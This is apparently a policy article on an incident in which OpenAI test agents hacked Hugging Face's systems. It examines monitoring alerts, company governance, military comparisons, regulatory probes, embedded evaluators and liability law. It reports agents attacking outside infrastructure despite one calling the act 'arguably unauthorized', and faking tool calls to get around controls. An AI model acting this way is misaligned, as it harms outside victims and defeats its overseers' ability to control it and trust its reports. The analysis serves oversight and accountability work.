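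The most useful change may be a new rule about alerts. Software now monitors the written reasoning of OpenAI's strongest models while they use tools, and it pages staff at any hour about the most severe signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. This makes pausing the default, whereas on 27 June the responders had to find a reason to stop. They could hardly have called that alert false, since they had already traced it to the test. However, the rule would have helped only if the software had rated the alert as severe.

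Most such alarms will probably be false, as they are when a company monitors customers. False alarms matter less here because a mistaken pause delays an experiment but doesn't lock out a paying customer. OpenAI is also building tools to end a test automatically if nobody responds to an alarm.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. It made this estimate after studying the attack in detail, so it is weaker evidence of how the monitoring would handle an unfamiliar attack. A page would also have helped little if the person who answered it had made the same decision as the staff did on 27 June.

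OpenAI's investigation also casts doubt on how the company set up the test. The models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and harness that ChatGPT uses, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some conditions. Although a test of hacking skill cannot include a classifier that blocks hacking, it can include a monitor that only reads what the model does. OpenAI already had such monitors on many training runs and on most of its internal coding work but did not run them on this test.

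OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, said that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. The framework was still in progress, and OpenAI would like the documentation to develop into safety cases, the evidence-based arguments that nuclear operators and aircraft makers prepare to show that a system is safe enough. The documentation would give someone a specific claim to sign, such as that the agents cannot reach the internet, and make it easier to find out later who believed it and why.

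### Who decides at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the company's formal process for decisions about dangerous capabilities. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from across the company, assesses what a model can do and whether its safeguards are adequate, then makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, may accept or reject it. The Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, can review the decision and demand reports, and the board can reverse it. In 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed to OpenAI's restructuring, they secured a commitment that the committee could halt a release.

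If the advisory group recommended holding a model back for a month so that staff could test its monitoring, the chief executive could still release it the next day. The model would stay on sale unless the committee or the board learned of the disagreement and intervened.

This process is built around releases and the framework's very high threshold for harm. The prototype was never going to be released, and the damage to Hugging Face was far below that threshold. The most important decision before the attack therefore fell to whoever was on call. After the attack, OpenAI submitted its investigation and repairs to the advisory group and the committee for review.

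Anthropic's counterpart to OpenAI's framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy. One employee, the responsible scaling officer, has the job of making sure that the company carries it out. The officer and the chief executive both approve the main judgements about risk and share those judgements with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect a majority of its directors. The board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Trust.

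On paper, the officer is stronger than OpenAI's advisory group, since a required approval is harder to ignore than a recommendation. But the officer is still an employee who works under the chief executive. The Trust is more independent, but its power to choose directors changes a company's direction over months, which is too slow to stop a test that is already going wrong. Anthropic's arrangement did not prevent similar accidents either. Axios reported that Anthropic and Meta both disclosed, in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, that their models had hacked real systems during tests.

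### A developer and a military command

The table compares a developer such as OpenAI with a military command such as Army Cyber Command.

| | AI developer | Military command |
|---|---|---|
| Who may order an act against a target | Nobody, unless the target's owner consents or the government lawfully authorises it | The president, the defense secretary or an officer with delegated authority |
| Who may stop it | On-call staff and executives, under company rules | Any commander with authority over the operation, while operators must stop at the limits of their orders |
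| What must be in writing | Assessments before a major release, under company policy, with less required for an internal test | The plan, the order and, for sensitive operations, a notice to Congress |
| Legal duties | Laws on hacking and negligence, and some duties to report incidents | The limits of the delegated authority, the law of war and duties to notify Congress |
| Personal consequences | Dismissal, or prosecution if a person intended the crime | Removal, discipline or court martial, even for some kinds of carelessness |
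| Outside oversight | Regulators and courts, usually afterwards, and evaluators whom the company admits | Committees of Congress, mostly in secret |
| Public disclosure | OpenAI published a detailed report six weeks after the attack | Usually none |

Companies could write down the limits of an operation before it starts, as militaries do. An approval for the July test could have listed the few systems that agents were allowed to touch and named one person responsible for the test. This would not have restrained the agents, but it would have made the decision on 27 June much easier, because staff would only have had to see that the activity was outside the list, without judging how dangerous it was.

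The rule on American military firing ranges suits such tests even better. Anyone who sees something unsafe can call a cease-fire, but only the person in charge can order firing to resume. Under a similar rule, the team that noticed the agents' messages in May could have stopped the run on its own authority, and a senior person would have had to hear what the team had seen before the run could restart. OpenAI says its revised incident plan will specify who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, but it has not published the details.

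The US Air Force also runs two separate investigations after a serious crash. A safety board looks for the causes and keeps witnesses' statements confidential so that people will admit mistakes. A different board gathers facts for the public, for legal claims and for possible discipline. OpenAI had one investigation. According to the technical report, experts including the security company CrowdStrike assisted its outside lawyers. Companies often have experts work for their lawyers so that they can keep the experts' findings out of court. The Decoder reports that METR has proposed that AI companies log all such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigation. That could provide some of the benefits of the Air Force's separate boards.

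A military commander may lawfully order an intrusion, and much of military procedure therefore exists to decide which intrusions are worth the risk. A company has no such authority, and no one at OpenAI could have made the attack on Hugging Face lawful by approving it. A laboratory that handles dangerous germs is a better model for an internal test, because its main task is to make sure nothing gets out. A company cannot rely on military discipline either. Unlike a soldier, who commits a crime by walking away from his post, an engineer who thinks a test is reckless can resign and, within the limits of confidentiality agreements, explain why.

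The military is much weaker on disclosure. Hugging Face announced the break-in three days after it ended, OpenAI admitted its part within five more days, and a timeline of what went wrong is now public. If an Army agent strayed from its target into a hospital's network abroad, the public might never hear of it, and other countries' armed forces would not learn from the mistake. The victim would also have less chance of compensation. Hugging Face can sue OpenAI in an American court, but the law that lets people sue the US government for negligence excludes claims that arise in a foreign country.

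Companies' disclosures are still largely voluntary. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. Deception by a model can also count if the model uses it to get around its developer's controls in a way that materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. MeriTalk reports that the July agents successfully faked tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, though METR considered this small in scale. Lawyers could argue about whether this meets the standard and whether it falls under an exception for tests designed to bring out such deception.

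### What the investigations have produced

Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened his inquiry on 9 September. CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident* reports that his letter contained 16 detailed questions and set a deadline of 1 October. Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator from Maryland, separately asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they need to assess its models. OpenAI responded to the senators by pointing to the investigation it had already published, according to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). A senator's letter has no legal force unless a committee follows it with a subpoena. Hawley seems not to have published any findings by early December.

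The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has more power, because it can ask a court to enforce its demands. PYMNTS's *FTC Subpoenas AI Companies Over Security Breaches Amid Shifting White House Policy* reports that the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas of more than 50 pages each on 14 October, covering the incidents, privacy policies and marketing materials. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the subpoenas concern possible violations of consumer protection law. Under that law, the FTC could treat a company's claim as deceptive if the company told customers that its agents stayed within their permissions and knew otherwise, but the law has no specific rule on how to contain an agent during a test. The FTC does not appear to have brought a case by early December.

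State governments have gone further. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and Knowles (2026), in *Katherine Robertson*, reported on 18 September that the state was still complaining of missing material. California's attorney general also issued an investigative subpoena for the company's records on the incident, according to finanzen.at's *Kalifornien zwingt OpenAI zur Herausgabe von Hugging-Face-Akten* (2026), published on 5 October.

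California sued OpenAI in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". He blamed a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". OpenAI can contest these allegations, including the number of incidents and what counts as one. The number is not surprising, though, since The Straits Times reports that OpenAI itself has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. If the suit survives the early stages, California's lawyers can demand internal messages and question under oath the people who decided on 27 June to let the test run, which could produce evidence that nobody outside the company has seen.

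### The accord and the embedded evaluators

On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies pledged, among other things, to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, so a company that broke the pledge would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure, but no legal penalty. Illinois has written audits of AI developers into state law, which it can enforce. The law does not appear to have led to a published audit by December.

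The accord has had some effect, because both Anthropic and OpenAI cite it when they describe their arrangements with evaluators. They made their stronger promises earlier that month, when Dario Amodei pledged to embed independent evaluators at Anthropic and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic has come closer to keeping its promise. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), it announced that it had begun to give a METR team access like that of its own employees. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrowly defined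 redactions, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what was redacted.

The other evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom. The nonprofit SecureBio, which is reviewing a chapter on chemical and biological weapons, needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic says it may expand SecureBio's rights after that review.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models while they are in training.

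These are sensible subjects, but the access is narrower than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of partners but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's commitment.

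Access to staff matters in a case like this one. An evaluator could learn from logs that an alert went off on 27 June, but only the people on duty could explain why they thought it safe to continue and whether they felt free to stop an important test.

Staff may be reluctant to talk to outside evaluators. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a reprint of a CNBC report, says that OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this. The public evidence does not settle who is right. A company could avoid such disputes by writing down what staff may tell an evaluator without asking first.

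METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August for a pilot review of its system for monitoring agents. They found several new weaknesses, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI told them that it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. The evaluators had agreed not to disclose independently what OpenAI removed. The reports from the four November agreements are still to come.

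Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. That is right, and it is a strong reason to give outside evaluators access before a model is ready for release. Apollo sells evaluation services, however, so it has a commercial interest in the argument. Access alone would also not have been enough in July, since OpenAI's own staff had it and saw the warning signs. None of the published terms gives an evaluator the power to stop a test, so an outsider who saw the same signs would still have had to persuade someone at the company to stop it.

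### Who is liable for an attack that nobody intended

Hugging Face reported the break-in to the police before it knew who was responsible. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed there was no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Prosecutors do not appear to have charged anyone.

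The main difficulty for a prosecutor is proving intent, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation, with or without malice. OpenAI's records show that one agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" in its written reasoning shortly before the agents went ahead. If an employee had written that, it would be powerful evidence of guilt. But OpenAI's software, like the Army's, cannot form criminal intent, and a company normally commits a crime only through what its employees or other human agents do and know.

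A prosecutor could try to show that employees deliberately avoided the truth, which American courts treat as knowledge. The employees must have believed it highly probable that the agents were breaking into outside systems and taken steps to avoid confirming it. But the staff on 27 June had looked into the alert, and the leaders in July had fixed what they thought was wrong before restarting. That looks like bad judgement, which is not enough under this statute. A developer that ignored the same signs today would find it harder to claim surprise, because developers now know what such agents can do.

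Civil law gives Hugging Face a better route. To win a negligence claim, it would have to show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused Hugging Face's losses. It could point to the May observations, the June alert, the July restart and the monitors that OpenAI already used elsewhere. A California law in force since January 2026 would prevent OpenAI from defending itself by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. Recovering damages would be harder, because many American courts limit negligence claims for purely financial losses, and the cost of investigating a break-in and replacing passwords may fall into that category.

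Another option is strict liability, which makes whoever does an unusually dangerous activity pay for the harm it causes, however careful they were. A construction company that uses explosives pays for the neighbour's broken windows even if it followed every rule. Testing an agent's hacking skill with its safeguards off is similar in that the developer chooses to run the test and profits from the research, while the victim may not know the test exists. Under strict liability, the victim also would not have to prove which of several teams made the mistake.

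Strict liability would push developers towards better containment, though one objection is that they might run fewer of these tests, which make models safer, if every accident were expensive. A test worth running should usually be worth insuring. A more serious objection is that liability would discourage disclosure. Each of the more than 100 notices that OpenAI has sent could prompt a claim for compensation, and a developer that expected this would have a reason not to search its old logs. Lawmakers who adopt strict liability should therefore also require developers to look for such incidents and report them, with a penalty for concealment well above the likely cost of compensating the victim.
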